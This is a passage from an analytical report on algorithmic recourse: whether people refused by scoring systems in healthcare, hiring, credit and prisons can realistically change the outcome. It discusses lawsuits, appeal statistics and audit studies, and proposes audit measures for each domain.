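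The correction couldn't reach everyone whom the equations had harmed. A programme needed old test results to show when a patient would have qualified, so someone who had rarely seen a doctor might have had no evidence to submit. The correction also missed patients who weren't on a waiting list because no doctor had referred them for a transplant. The number of kidneys stayed the same, so each patient who moved up overtook someone else. Adding up the years gained therefore doesn't measure the total benefit, but this isn't an objection to the correction, because the people overtaken had been ahead partly through an error.

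The important detail for an audit is that hospitals, which already had the records, were the ones required to act. Patients didn't need to know about the equation, understand it or apply. If the network had only allowed patients to request a correction, the result might have resembled expungement in Michigan, where very few eligible people applied.

### Appealing an insurance denial

When a US insurer refuses to pay for treatment, the patient usually has to appeal herself or find a doctor who will. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled people, often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that these plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, or 6.4% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the plans reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

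Of every 1,000 denials, people appealed 117 and won about 96. Nobody knows how many of the other 883 could have succeeded. People probably appeal stronger cases more often, so the 81.7% success rate is probably too high for the rest. But even if the rest were only half as likely to succeed, appeals would have reversed about 360 more denials. An audit would put recourse at just under 10% if it counted only successful appeals, and at over 80% if it assumed everyone could appeal as successfully as those who did.

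Appeals are much rarer among people who buy insurance through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. KFF found that insurers there denied 19% of claims for in-network care in 2023, that customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials on appeal. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Medicare Advantage, because many marketplace denials come after treatment and concern who pays, whereas a denied request in Medicare Advantage can prevent the treatment.

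Neither set breaks down appeals by race or income, but there is some evidence on denials. Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024) studied claims for preventive care, such as cancer screening, which insurers usually have to cover in full. The poorest patients had 43% higher odds of a denial than the richest, and insurers denied claims from Black, Hispanic and Asian patients more often than claims from white patients. If people with less money also find it harder to appeal, the gap in recourse is wider than the gap in denials. Testing that would require insurers to publish appeals by group.

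Lawsuits over algorithmic denials raise the same problem of who appeals. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, families allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care against doctors' advice. They say patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, and they treat this as the program's error rate. But they also say only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed, so those cases are weak evidence about the rest. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let those for breach of contract and bad faith go ahead. The ruling didn't settle how the insurer used the program. Patients have brought related suits against Humana, over the same program, and against Cigna, over a different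 one.

Delay also makes an appeal less useful. A patient who wins after leaving a nursing home may get her money back, but only if she could pay for the care in the meantime or had already received it. Since January 2026, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to decide ordinary requests for treatment within seven days and to give a specific reason for any denial. The reason should help a patient or doctor decide what evidence to send, but it doesn't help a patient who is too ill to read the letter and has nobody to act for her.

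### What a health measure has to contain

A measure for healthcare should start with the people who would benefit from treatment and didn't get it, not with everyone who received a low score. A low score may be correct, and a person who doesn't need a liver doesn't need recourse to one. For those who do need the treatment, the main result is

$$\text{share}(T)=\frac{\text{people who would benefit and could get the treatment within } T \text{ by an acceptable route}}{\text{all people who would benefit but were refused or passed over}}$$

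The time limit $T$ should end before the patient's condition is likely to get much worse. Where treatment is scarce, as with liver transplants, an auditor also has to say whether one patient's gain would leave another worse off.

An acceptable route can't require the patient to get sicker, spend more on care she doesn't need, or change a measurement without changing her health. Stopping smoking before an operation may qualify, if it makes the operation safer and she can do it in time. The auditor would have to ask her whether she can, just as a lender would have to ask a loan applicant about savings.

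The measure also has to include actions that institutions can take, such as correcting a record, referring the patient, requesting a higher score or replacing a bad target. An auditor should count these separately from the patient's own actions, and should count only those the institution has a duty to take or regularly takes. Otherwise a hospital could claim that every patient has recourse because its managers might redesign the score.

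Evaluating appeals requires three figures, by group where possible: how many people who were refused could appeal in practice, how many did, and how many won in time for the treatment to help. Independent doctors could review a random sample of the denials that were never appealed to estimate what would have happened if those people had appealed.

Suppose 100 patients who need a treatment don't get it. The model would accept 90 of them if their test results got worse. Five could qualify by safely improving their health, another 20 have an error that the hospital must correct, and 15 more could win an appeal in time. An audit of the action set would report recourse for at least 90 patients, but only 40 have an acceptable route, and only 5 of those would qualify by changing their own health.

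## Employment: unknown reasons, limited places and unequal returns to the same effort

A rejected job applicant can usually do more to improve her prospects than a patient can. She can take a course, gain experience or rewrite her résumé. But she rarely learns what to change, and by the time she has made the change, the employer has usually hired someone else. Recourse in hiring therefore tends to improve her chances at the next vacancy, often with another employer, rather than reverse the first decision.

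### Rejection without a reason

US lenders must tell applicants why they were refused, but employers have no general duty of this kind under federal law. An applicant who hears nothing back may not know that a program scored her. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys finding that more than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring. Few people have sued, partly because, experts say, applicants don't know about the software.

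The biggest lawsuit so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a federal court in California in 2023. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes one of the disputed features, which compares the skills in a job posting with those in a CV and rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening features, and that all of them turned him down.

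A run of rejections like that is weak evidence by itself. If each application independently had a 2% chance of success, about 13% of people would fail 100 times in a row. At 5%, only 0.6% would. Applicants can't tell whether chance or a bad score explains their rejections unless they know whether they were scored.

The court has let the applicants sue Workday as an agent of the employers, but it has not decided whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to break up that group and refuse a wider class action, and that she will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

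Workday argues that the group claim should end because nothing shows its AI ever scored most of the people who joined it. It points out that applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. That similarity is also the applicants' difficulty, because they can't tell a rejection caused by a score from any other.

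The evidence that would settle the matter is hard to get. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert received no age data and so did not analyse age. An outside auditor who wanted to compare groups would face the same obstacles.

In June 2026 the judge in the case let a plaintiff argue that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability or illness. An applicant can avoid new gaps but can't erase a past one, just as a defendant can't erase a past conviction from a risk score. An action set that lists "months in work" as an input that can increase would leave out this limit.

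### A lawsuit over the right to see the score

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, takes a different approach. According to AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc*, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects data on applicants from sources such as LinkedIn and location tracking, scores each person from 0 to 5 on likely success in the job, and filters out low scorers before any human reads their applications. In an interview quoted by the National Law Review, Erin Kistler, one of the two plaintiffs, complained that she gets no feedback, "so I can't address the issues".

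The plaintiffs argue that the scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that lets borrowers dispute errors in their credit files. This claim doesn't require them to prove bias. If they are right, applicants could see, dispute and correct what Eightfold holds on them, according to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that employers would also have to send a notice before rejecting anyone because of a report, wait a reasonable time, and then send a second notice.

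The first notice could matter a good deal in hiring because it would arrive while the job was still open. But a right to dispute mainly helps people whose data are wrong. An applicant who learns that she scored 2 out of 5 based on accurate data still doesn't know what would raise her score to 4.

In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It says employers use its software internally to analyse information that applicants provide, and that the Act doesn't apply to this, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The CFPB said in 2024 that the Act covers algorithmic scores used in hiring, but it has since rescinded that guidance, as Built In notes. Whether the Act applies was still undecided on 1 October 2026, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

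### What employers have to disclose in December 2026

Several states and one city have gone further than federal law. Most of the dates below come from Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), and the details on Colorado come from Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*.

| Rule | Status | What an applicant learns |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | 10 business days' notice of the tool, and the published results of a yearly bias audit |
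| California, civil rights regulations | In force since October 2025 | Nothing new; discrimination law covers automated systems |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | In force since January 2026 | That the employer uses AI in hiring decisions |
| California, privacy regulations | From 1 January 2027 | Notice before use and, on request, how the tool reached its result |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | Notice before use and, within 30 days of a rejection, the role the tool played |
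| EU, Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Which automated systems a work platform uses in recruitment |

No US rule already in force entitles a rejected applicant to know what counted against her. New York's bias audits compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and race, so they can't show whether an applicant who improves becomes more likely to be selected. The city also enforced its rules poorly for years. The state comptroller called enforcement ineffective in December 2025, and Mills reports that the city issued its first real fines only after that. Illinois drafted rules that would have made employers name the product and the kinds of data it uses, but withdrew them in June 2026.

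Colorado's law will be the most useful of these for recourse. Applicants will be able to correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but only as far as that is commercially reasonable. They can't sue under the law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Reconsideration may also help very little if the employer has already filled the post.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, but it does more for existing account holders than for applicants. A platform that suspends or closes an account must give written reasons and must answer a request for review within two weeks. Other job applicants in the EU have the general right to contest fully automated decisions, but may have to wait until December 2027 to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act.

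### When thirty people reach last year's standard

An employer with ten vacancies can hire only ten people, even if thirty good candidates apply, whereas a lender can in principle approve everyone who meets its standard.

Suppose 100 people apply for 10 places, and 30 of them reach last year's cut-off score. Of those 30, 12 are new applicants, and 18 are people the employer rejected last year who did exactly what it advised. Even if all 10 places went to returning applicants, 8 of the 18 would be rejected again. If the 18 scored exactly the old cut-off and the 12 new applicants all scored higher, all 18 would be rejected. An audit that keeps the cut-off fixed would still count all 18 as having recourse.

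The same audit would make an even larger error if it covered everyone the employer rejected last year. Each of them could perhaps have reached the top ten if nobody else had changed, but they could not all have done so together, so adding up the individual results overstates how many people can succeed.

Fonseca and colleagues simulated this kind of competition in *Setting the Right Expectations*. The simulation starts with 100 applicants, each with two randomly generated inputs. At every step a model scores them all, and the ten highest get the places and leave. The others learn how to reach the lowest successful score, and some of them act on it. Between 8 and 12 newcomers then join, and the process repeats for 50 steps. The researchers measure how reliable the advice is at step $t$ as

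$$RR_t=\frac{|C_t\cap P_t|}{|C_t|}$$

where $C_t$ contains the returning applicants who have reached the previous cut-off, and $P_t$ the people who get a place. In the example with 18 returning applicants, reliability is at most 10/18, or 56%, and may be zero.

The results depend on how people respond to advice. In the version where they either follow it exactly or do nothing, reliability tended to fall over time in every setting. It was close to zero once recourse was fairly easy (about 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1) and at least nine newcomers arrived at each step. Advice could fail even though the cut-off hardly moved, because many applicants had aimed for and reached the same score, and there weren't enough places for them all.

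In a second version, people could overshoot or fall short of the advice. Reliability was volatile, and the cut-off fell whenever fewer newcomers arrived than there were places. A falling cut-off keeps the advice valid but means people worked harder than they needed to. In a third version, people close to the cut-off were more likely to act. This generally made the advice less reliable, probably because more of them crossed the cut-off at once. Across all the simulations, the cut-off was rarely stable.

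One sentence in the paper's summary says that reliability falls as recourse gets harder, but the individual results show the opposite. The paper defines its parameter $g$ so that higher values mean easier recourse, but the summary calls $g$ "difficulty". The results make more sense with the original definition, since easier recourse means more competitors.

The applicants are artificial, and even the outcomes used to train the model were random. Simulated applicants leave only by winning a place, whereas real applicants also take other jobs, so real queues may be less crowded. The simulation is more useful for showing that good advice can fail than for estimating how often it does.

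Fonseca and colleagues suggest telling people how likely they are to succeed if they make a change by a given date. An employer could estimate this from the number of new applicants, the number who reapply and how much they typically improve. In the example, it could tell applicants that reaching last year's score gives them about a one-in-three chance. An applicant might still decide that a course is worth taking, particularly if other employers value it, but a qualification that only moves her up one employer's ranking is much less likely to be worth the effort.

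### Applying elsewhere with the same score

When one employer has too few places, the usual answer is to apply to another. This works less well if both employers use the same hiring tool.

Suppose that five employers each reject 80% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, about 33% of people who apply to all five get rejected by all five. If all five use the same score with the same cut-off, 80% do. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this by dividing the observed rate of failing everywhere by the rate expected from independent decisions:

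$$H=\frac{P(\text{rejected by all})}{\prod_i P(\text{rejected by employer } i)}$$

Here $H$ is 0.80/0.33, or about 2.4. In experiments, models trained on the same data reliably shared more failures. Building models on the same pretrained system had mixed effects.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. The systems all got the same cases wrong more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and improvements to one system rarely fixed those cases. Neither study used hiring decisions, so they show that machine learning systems can share failures but not how often this happens to job applicants.

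Workday disputes that its customers share a tool in this sense. It told the court that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data. It also said that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. If so, two employers with the same vendor may rank the same person quite differently, and an auditor would have to compare their actual decisions.

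When there are more applicants than jobs, a ranking shared by every employer leaves the same people without a job each time, whereas different rankings would give them an occasional chance. Sharing a ranking doesn't seem to reduce the number of people hired, though, if every employer has posts to fill, because the highest-ranked applicants can take only one job each and the remaining jobs go to people further down. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, find that more applicants get their first choice when employers share a ranking, although some individuals are worse off.

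When employers share a score, the right improvement is also more valuable because it could open up jobs at many of them at once, but only for applicants who know what to improve.

### Better résumés and who benefits from them

Even when applicants know what to improve and a job is open, the same improvement may help one more than another. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) tested this by answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They assigned each résumé a name common among either white or Black Americans, and made half of the résumés better, for example with more experience, fewer employment gaps or an extra certificate.

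| | Weaker résumé | Better résumé | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names: callbacks | 8.5% | 10.8% | 2.3 points |
| Black names: callbacks | 6.2% | 6.7% | 0.5 points |

Applicants with Black names and better résumés got fewer callbacks than applicants with white names and weaker résumés. A better résumé increased callbacks about four and a half times as much for applicants with white names as for those with Black names.

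The average gap in callbacks is reliable, but the difference between the two groups' gains from better résumés could easily be due to chance. That difference is 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6 given some 1,200 résumés for each combination of race and résumé quality. When the researchers instead used callbacks to predict which résumés were good, better résumés significantly raised callbacks for both groups, by 6.4 points for white names and 3.2 for Black names.

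Later experiments confirm the gap in callbacks more clearly than the gap in returns. Quillian and colleagues (2017) combined US field experiments since 1989 and found that white applicants got on average 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, with no sign of a decline over time. Gaddis (2015), in *Discrimination in the Credential Society*, varied the university on about 1,000 applications. Employers responded to nearly 18% of white candidates from elite universities and just over 11% of those from less selective ones. For Black candidates, the figures were about 13% and just under 7%. An elite degree added roughly six percentage points for both groups, but Black candidates with one got responses at only about the same rate as white candidates without one, and for lower-paid jobs.

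In this study, a Black applicant needed an elite degree to get about the same response as a white applicant without one. An auditor who compared only the gains from the degree could still correctly say that the groups had equal returns to effort in callbacks. Audits should therefore report each group's callback rate as well as its gain.

Kline, Rose and Walters ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. A Black applicant may therefore gain as much from choosing where to apply as from earning another certificate, if she can find out which companies to avoid.

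These experiments mostly record what employers did, regardless of whether a person or a program read the résumé, so they don't show how much a scoring tool would narrow or widen the gap.

### Rewriting the résumé instead of improving it

Rewriting a résumé with a language model takes minutes and is often free, so it may be the most feasible change in any of the four domains. It can also improve an applicant's chances because the screening is biased. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that language models used to screen résumés tend to choose those they wrote over others, even when the qualifications are the same. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Simple changes to the screening cut the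 bias by more than half.

König and colleagues distinguish acceptance from improvement, and here the applicant is accepted without becoming any better at the job. Her chances depend on access to a particular tool, and she would usually have to guess which one the employer uses. An audit that lists "résumé wording" as an input anyone can change would still report excellent recourse. The advantage lasts only while other people don't do the same, since there are still only ten places when all 100 applicants have rewritten their résumés.

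Help with writing can have real value, though. In an experiment with nearly half a million job seekers on an online labour market, Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) gave some of them automatic help with the writing in their résumés. Those people were 8% more likely to be hired, and the employers who hired them were no less satisfied. If the help had mainly disguised weak candidates, we would expect some of those employers to be disappointed. It may instead have let employers see abilities that poor writing had hidden, which matters most for people who write in a second language.

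*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies job applications on the platform Freelancer.com. Employers there used to value applications tailored to the job, because writing one took effort and good workers were more likely to make it. After language models arrived, employers stopped valuing them. The paper estimates that if written applications carried no information about ability, the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

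The two results are compatible because the experiment gave help to only some people in the market, while the model describes a market in which everyone has it. A single applicant should probably use the tool, but an employer that advised all its applicants to use it would gain nothing and would know less about them afterwards.

### What a hiring measure has to contain

A measure of recourse in hiring should start with disclosure, because an applicant can't act on a score she doesn't know about. The simplest figure is the share of rejected applicants who learned that a tool had ranked them and which parts of the application had lowered their scores. An employer that only posts a general notice on its careers page would score zero for telling applicants what lowered their scores.

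The next part is what people get for their effort. Predicted scores won't do here, because they leave out both competition and the people who make the final choice. An auditor should count actual callbacks, separately for each group $g$:

$$\text{return}_g=\frac{P(\text{callback}\mid \text{improved},g)-P(\text{callback}\mid \text{not improved},g)}{\text{average effort that the improvement takes in group } g}$$

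Comparing real applicants who did and didn't improve would be misleading, since those who finish a course may differ in other ways. An auditor can avoid this problem when measuring the gain by sending résumés that vary at random. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between Bertrand and Mullainathan's two gains, the auditor would need about 29,000 résumés, six times as many as they sent. To measure the effort, the auditor has to ask people how long the improvement took them.

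Both the gain from a certificate and the effort needed to earn it can differ between groups. Suppose a certificate raises callbacks by 3 percentage points in one group and 1 in another. If it takes 50 hours in the first group and 100 in the second, where more people have to study around a second job, the return per hour is six times as high in the first. An audit of callbacks alone would show only a threefold difference. The auditor should also state how many places there were and how many people competed for them, since a return measured in a year with many vacancies may disappear the next year.

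Finally, the audit has to cover more than one employer. It should report the share of people rejected by every employer using the tool, and compare it with the share expected if the employers decided independently. Some overlap is legitimate, since every hospital should reject a nursing applicant who has no licence, so the auditor needs to compare only people who meet the job's basic requirements. The auditor would also need employers to share the data that the court in *Mobley* declined to order from Workday.

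## Writing a recourse measure for each domain

Before measuring recourse in any of the four domains, an auditor has to specify which decision counts, who may act, what they may do, by when, and with how much effort. If the auditor leaves any of these open, two correct audits of the same model can reach different results.

The table lists answers to the questions for one decision in each domain, so an auditor of bail decisions or small-business loans would have to answer them again.

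| Field | Credit | Criminal justice | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and favourable outcome | Approval of the loan requested, after any staff review | Earlier release from federal prison | Getting a treatment that would benefit the patient | A callback for a comparable job |
| Who may act | Applicant; lender or credit agency for errors | Prisoner; prison for course places | Patient, clinician, hospital or insurer | Applicant |
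| Action set | Repay debt, save, earn more, wait for records to expire | Courses, drug treatment, work programmes, good conduct | Safe changes to health, corrections, referrals, appeals | Training, experience, a clearer résumé |
| Evidence for the action set | Bank records, records of people who reapplied | Course places, waiting lists, completion records | Clinical trials, independent review of refusals | Randomised résumés, applicants' reports of hours spent |
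| Time limit | 6, 12 and 24 months | Release date, less the time he could save | Before the patient is likely to get much worse | 12 months |
| Effort limit | Savings, and income left after essential costs | Programmes he can enter and finish | What the patient can safely do and afford | Hours and money the applicant can spare |
| Must the true outcome improve? | Yes, except when correcting an error | No, but report reoffending | Yes, for the patient's own changes | Yes; count rewording separately |
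| Denominator | Everyone refused, with or without a score | All eligible prisoners; also those who start above low risk | Everyone who would benefit but went without | Rejected applicants who meet the basic requirements |
| Who counts as lacking recourse | Anyone with no feasible route to approval in time | Anyone who can't leave earlier, even if his score can fall | Anyone with no acceptable route, even if getting sicker would work | Anyone with under a 50% chance of a callback in 20 applications, even after improving |
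| Groups compared | Race, sex, age; people with and without a score | Race and age, separately for men and women | Race, income and age, among equally ill people | Race, sex, age, disability |

### Reasons for the entries

The first row lists the outcome the person wants, which may differ from what the model predicts. A prisoner can lower his score without being released any earlier, and a patient can raise hers by getting sicker. In lending, staff may overrule the model. In hiring, an auditor using invented résumés can test the process only as far as the callback.

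The second row includes institutions only where they have a duty to act or regularly do so. It omits employers because few rejected applicants can yet make them correct anything, though Colorado's new law will change that in January 2027.

People in each domain already take the actions listed, but the auditor still needs evidence of what those actions achieve. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that recourse involves a second decision about the same person, whose circumstances may have changed in ways nobody recorded. They develop methods that use paired records of people before and after they act. Prisons have such records because they rescore everyone, and lenders have them for people who reapply. Medicine has evidence from clinical trials. Employers rarely see the same applicant twice, so randomised résumés are the better source for hiring.

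Borrowers need money at different times, so the credit audit reports several time limits. The prisoner's limit depends on his release date, and the patient's depends on how fast her illness progresses. In hiring, twelve months is a compromise because it allows time for many courses, but the current vacancy will no longer be open.

Effort limits have to come from the people affected, because the same advice can require very different things of them. Barrainkua and colleagues give the example of telling every rejected student to retake a standardised test, which is easy only for those who can pay for tutoring and several attempts. For a prisoner, the obstacle is more often a course with no places left than a lack of money. A patient's limit has to include safety as well as cost, and a job applicant's has to include the time she has left after work and family.

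The row on the true outcome applies the distinction between acceptance and improvement. Ignoring that distinction can force a model's owner to keep redesigning the model, according to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*. Recourse should therefore make borrowers more likely to repay and job applicants better candidates, unless it only corrects an error. Changes a patient makes herself should improve her health, but a referral doesn't have to, since she already needs the treatment. Prisoners are the exception and needn't show improvement, since the law rewards finishing approved programmes and a prisoner shouldn't lose recourse because the prison never tested whether its courses work.

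Each denominator includes people an audit could easily miss, such as borrowers without a credit score and patients no doctor referred. The prison audit needs two denominators because the comparison between Black and white men reverses depending on which prisoners are counted. The hiring audit leaves out applicants any employer could reasonably reject.

In hiring, an applicant can improve her chances but can't guarantee a job, so the auditor has to choose a threshold, such as a 50% chance of at least one callback from 20 applications. At a callback rate of 6.7%, 20 independent applications give a 75% chance, but the chance could be much lower if the employers share a screening tool. Both the 50% and the 20 are arbitrary, so the auditor should also publish results for other values.

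The groups compared in each domain depend on how its system works. Borrowers without a credit score may have no quick way to get one. Federal prisons score men and women on different scales. In healthcare, comparing equally ill patients keeps differences in need from being mistaken for differences in access. In employment, the lawsuit against Workday concerns both age and disability.

### Testing the six-step audit

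Popoola and Sheppard propose an audit of their own, which they want to become the standard for deployed systems. It has six steps:

1. Compare the model's decisions and errors between groups.
2. Compare the explanations that each group receives.
3. Switch a protected attribute, such as race, and check whether the explanation changes.
4. Compare the mean cost of recourse between groups.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on later data or under changed conditions.
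6. Ask people from the affected groups whether they understand the explanation, know how to contest the decision and find it fair.

Steps 1 to 4 are the minimum for any system. Popoola and Sheppard recommend the other two for high-stakes decisions.

Most of the audit concerns explanations, and only step 4 measures recourse. Step 4 leaves open who may act, by when, and whether the true outcome improves. It can measure effort as a distance between profiles, the number of inputs that change, or a score based on Ustun and colleagues' work. The first two are uniform measures, which Popoola and Sheppard warn against in their own discussion of the four domains. Both are also averages, so step 4 would find no disparity in the earlier example, where two groups each needed two months of effort but 5% of refused people in one group and 40% in the other had no recourse.

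Popoola and Sheppard partly recognise the problem. They say that step 4 tests for unequal ability to act, but that step 6 detects inequalities of this kind that the first five steps miss, so a minimum audit would omit the step that could find them. Even step 6 doesn't involve asking participants whether they could make the recommended change.

The result of step 4 can also depend on which program searches for counterfactuals, so two auditors could both follow the step correctly and get different results for the same lender. The type of model may matter less. Cavus and Yardimci found no significant difference in the distance gap between three model types ($p = 0.058$), but this is weak evidence because they used only five datasets.

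Step 4 of the audit does allow better tools. Ustun and colleagues' method uses an action set, and Popoola and Sheppard recommend another method that flags groups for which no action works often enough. But step 4 should first report the share of each group without feasible recourse, and then the cost of recourse for everyone else. In step 6, auditors should ask people who were refused whether they could make the change in time, and this step should be part of the minimum.

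### For and against separate measures

The best argument for separate measures is that effort has no common unit. One person has to find $2,430, another has to finish six courses, and a third has to stop smoking before an operation. Converting everything into money distorts the comparison. If an auditor values time at people's wages, 100 hours of study costs $1,500 for someone earning $15 an hour and $6,000 for someone earning $60, so the better-paid person appears to carry four times the burden. Percentiles remove the units, but moving up ten percentiles in savings may take a very different amount of effort from moving up ten in work experience.

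Time doesn't work as a common unit either. Over a year, a missed payment can drop off a credit report or a prisoner's risk score can fall, but a patient who needs a liver can die.

Against this, separate measures make it hard to compare domains, which is what testing Popoola and Sheppard's claim requires.

Separate measures also give discretion to whoever writes the action set, and Kothari and colleagues' audits of heloc showed how much its rules can change the result. The effort scale can have a similar effect. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train models that leave people recourse. On the Adult census data, 99.9% of people appeared to be either accepted or able to get accepted within the effort limit. The researchers didn't count this result because the effort scale, which they took from earlier work, assigned almost no effort to small increases in capital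 gains. Going from 0 to 1 counted as 0.0003, against a limit of 0.2. Unlike these researchers, a lender's own staff might have a reason to make the lender look good.

The worry about discretion applies to uniform measures too, since someone has to choose the scale for distance. Discretion is a reason to publish the rules and have outsiders check them. The loss of comparability is a more serious objection. Comparing domains by the share of people without recourse, and comparing recourse costs only within a domain, can answer much of it.

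The share of people who lack recourse has the same unit in every domain, but it depends on the time limit. Auditors should calculate it twice, once with the domain's own limit and once with a common limit, such as 12 months. If 30% of refused borrowers and 60% of prisoners lack recourse under their own limits, but 40% and 45% lack it at 12 months, most of the original difference comes from the time limits. Even equal shares would not mean equal harm, since being refused a loan is rarely as bad as being refused a liver transplant, so auditors should not average the four domains into one score.

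### Who should write and check the action set

The organisation that uses the model should write the first draft of the measure, because it knows what each input means. It shouldn't have the final say, since a generous action set makes its model look better. Debt advisers, prison teachers, doctors and recruiters can say which changes people manage in practice, and people who were refused can say what stopped them. An independent auditor should then set the final rules before seeing any results and publish them with the audit.

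Kothari and colleagues note that people can state such rules in ordinary language, so someone with no training in machine learning can dispute them. For example, a prisoner could easily correct the rule "A person can finish two courses in six months" if the courses have a nine-month waiting list.

Outsiders can sometimes check the work without the organisation's help, as Lawless and colleagues did with Pennsylvania's sentencing score. This is possible for simple public scores, but not for a lender's secret model or for anything that depends on a person's savings.

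The auditor should also check later how many people were approved. If the audit predicted that 70 of 100 refused people could get approved within a year, and only 40 did, someone should contact the other 30. Some will have lost interest, but others may have met an obstacle that the next action set should account for.

### What to do when people have no recourse

To address inequality caused by social and economic barriers, Popoola and Sheppard recommend advice that takes people's constraints into account. This helps someone who received the wrong advice, but not someone who has no feasible change to make. That person needs the model, the decision process or her circumstances to change.

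Dropping the inputs that people can't change can do little to improve recourse. Hossain and colleagues compared three models: an ordinary one, one that used only actionable inputs, and one trained with their own method, which rewards a model for leaving people a change within their reach. In the table, the first figure is accuracy and the second is the share of people who were accepted or could get accepted without moving any input by more than 20 percentiles. FICO is a fuller version of the heloc data, and the other two datasets concern reoffending.

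| Dataset | Ordinary model | Actionable inputs only | CERBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 73.4% / 54.2% | 72.2% / 62.8% | 72.8% / 99.2% |
| COMPAS | 68.4% / 82.6% | 68.5% / 85.4% | 68.0% / 99.0% |
| Bail | 70.7% / 36.6% | 67.8% / 41.0% | 70.2% / 76.9% |

Dropping inputs lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points and raised the second figure by less than nine points. A model that uses only changeable inputs can still require a bigger change than the limit allows. CERBO gave many more people recourse and lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

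CERBO, a method from Hossain and colleagues, also lets a lender set in advance the minimum share of refused people who must have recourse. The lender trains several models, tests them on data from people not used in training, and keeps the most accurate model that meets the minimum with high confidence. In simulations on six datasets with two effort limits each, CERBO could guarantee recourse to 70% of refused people in 11 of the 12 cases. In the cases where an older method could also give a guarantee, CERBO's median loss of accuracy was 0.17 points.

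These results are encouraging, but they measure actionable rather than feasible recourse, since everyone gets the same effort limit. They also don't show that people improve. On FICO, CERBO's model required an average change of about 5 percentiles, compared with 37 for the ordinary model, and such a small change may be weak evidence of whether someone will repay. A lender would have to check whether the model stays accurate after people make the required changes.

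Replacing an input can reduce accuracy less than dropping it. A lender can use "defaulted recently" in place of "ever defaulted", as Ustun and colleagues suggest, or let every record expire after a fixed period. The loss of accuracy depends on how well old records still predict behaviour, which the lender can measure by retraining the model without records older than, say, five years.

Adding an input that responds to effort, such as rent paid on time, needn't reduce accuracy and may increase it. But the new input may carry too little weight to help. If an applicant is two points short and a perfect rent record adds one, she still can't change her prediction. Collecting the data also costs money and takes away some privacy.

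Retraining takes time, and as Lawless and colleagues point out, the old model keeps doing harm until a new one replaces it. Human review can start sooner. If 22.2% of refused applicants had fixed predictions, as in one HELOC audit, a lender that refused 1,000 people would have to review about 222. The reviewer needs the power to approve and some information that the model lacks. Review could raise or lower accuracy, so the lender should track how well the applicants approved by reviewers repay. It should also compare groups, since reviewers may treat them differently, as Kentucky's judges did.

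Sometimes the better remedy is to change the person's circumstances. A prison can add course places, and a government can subsidise savings or training. Compensation is appropriate when an institution caused the harm and can no longer undo it, for example when an insurer approves care too late. These remedies don't directly lower the model's accuracy, but they cost money. Budde and colleagues argue that such help needs public and political involvement because it redistributes public resources.

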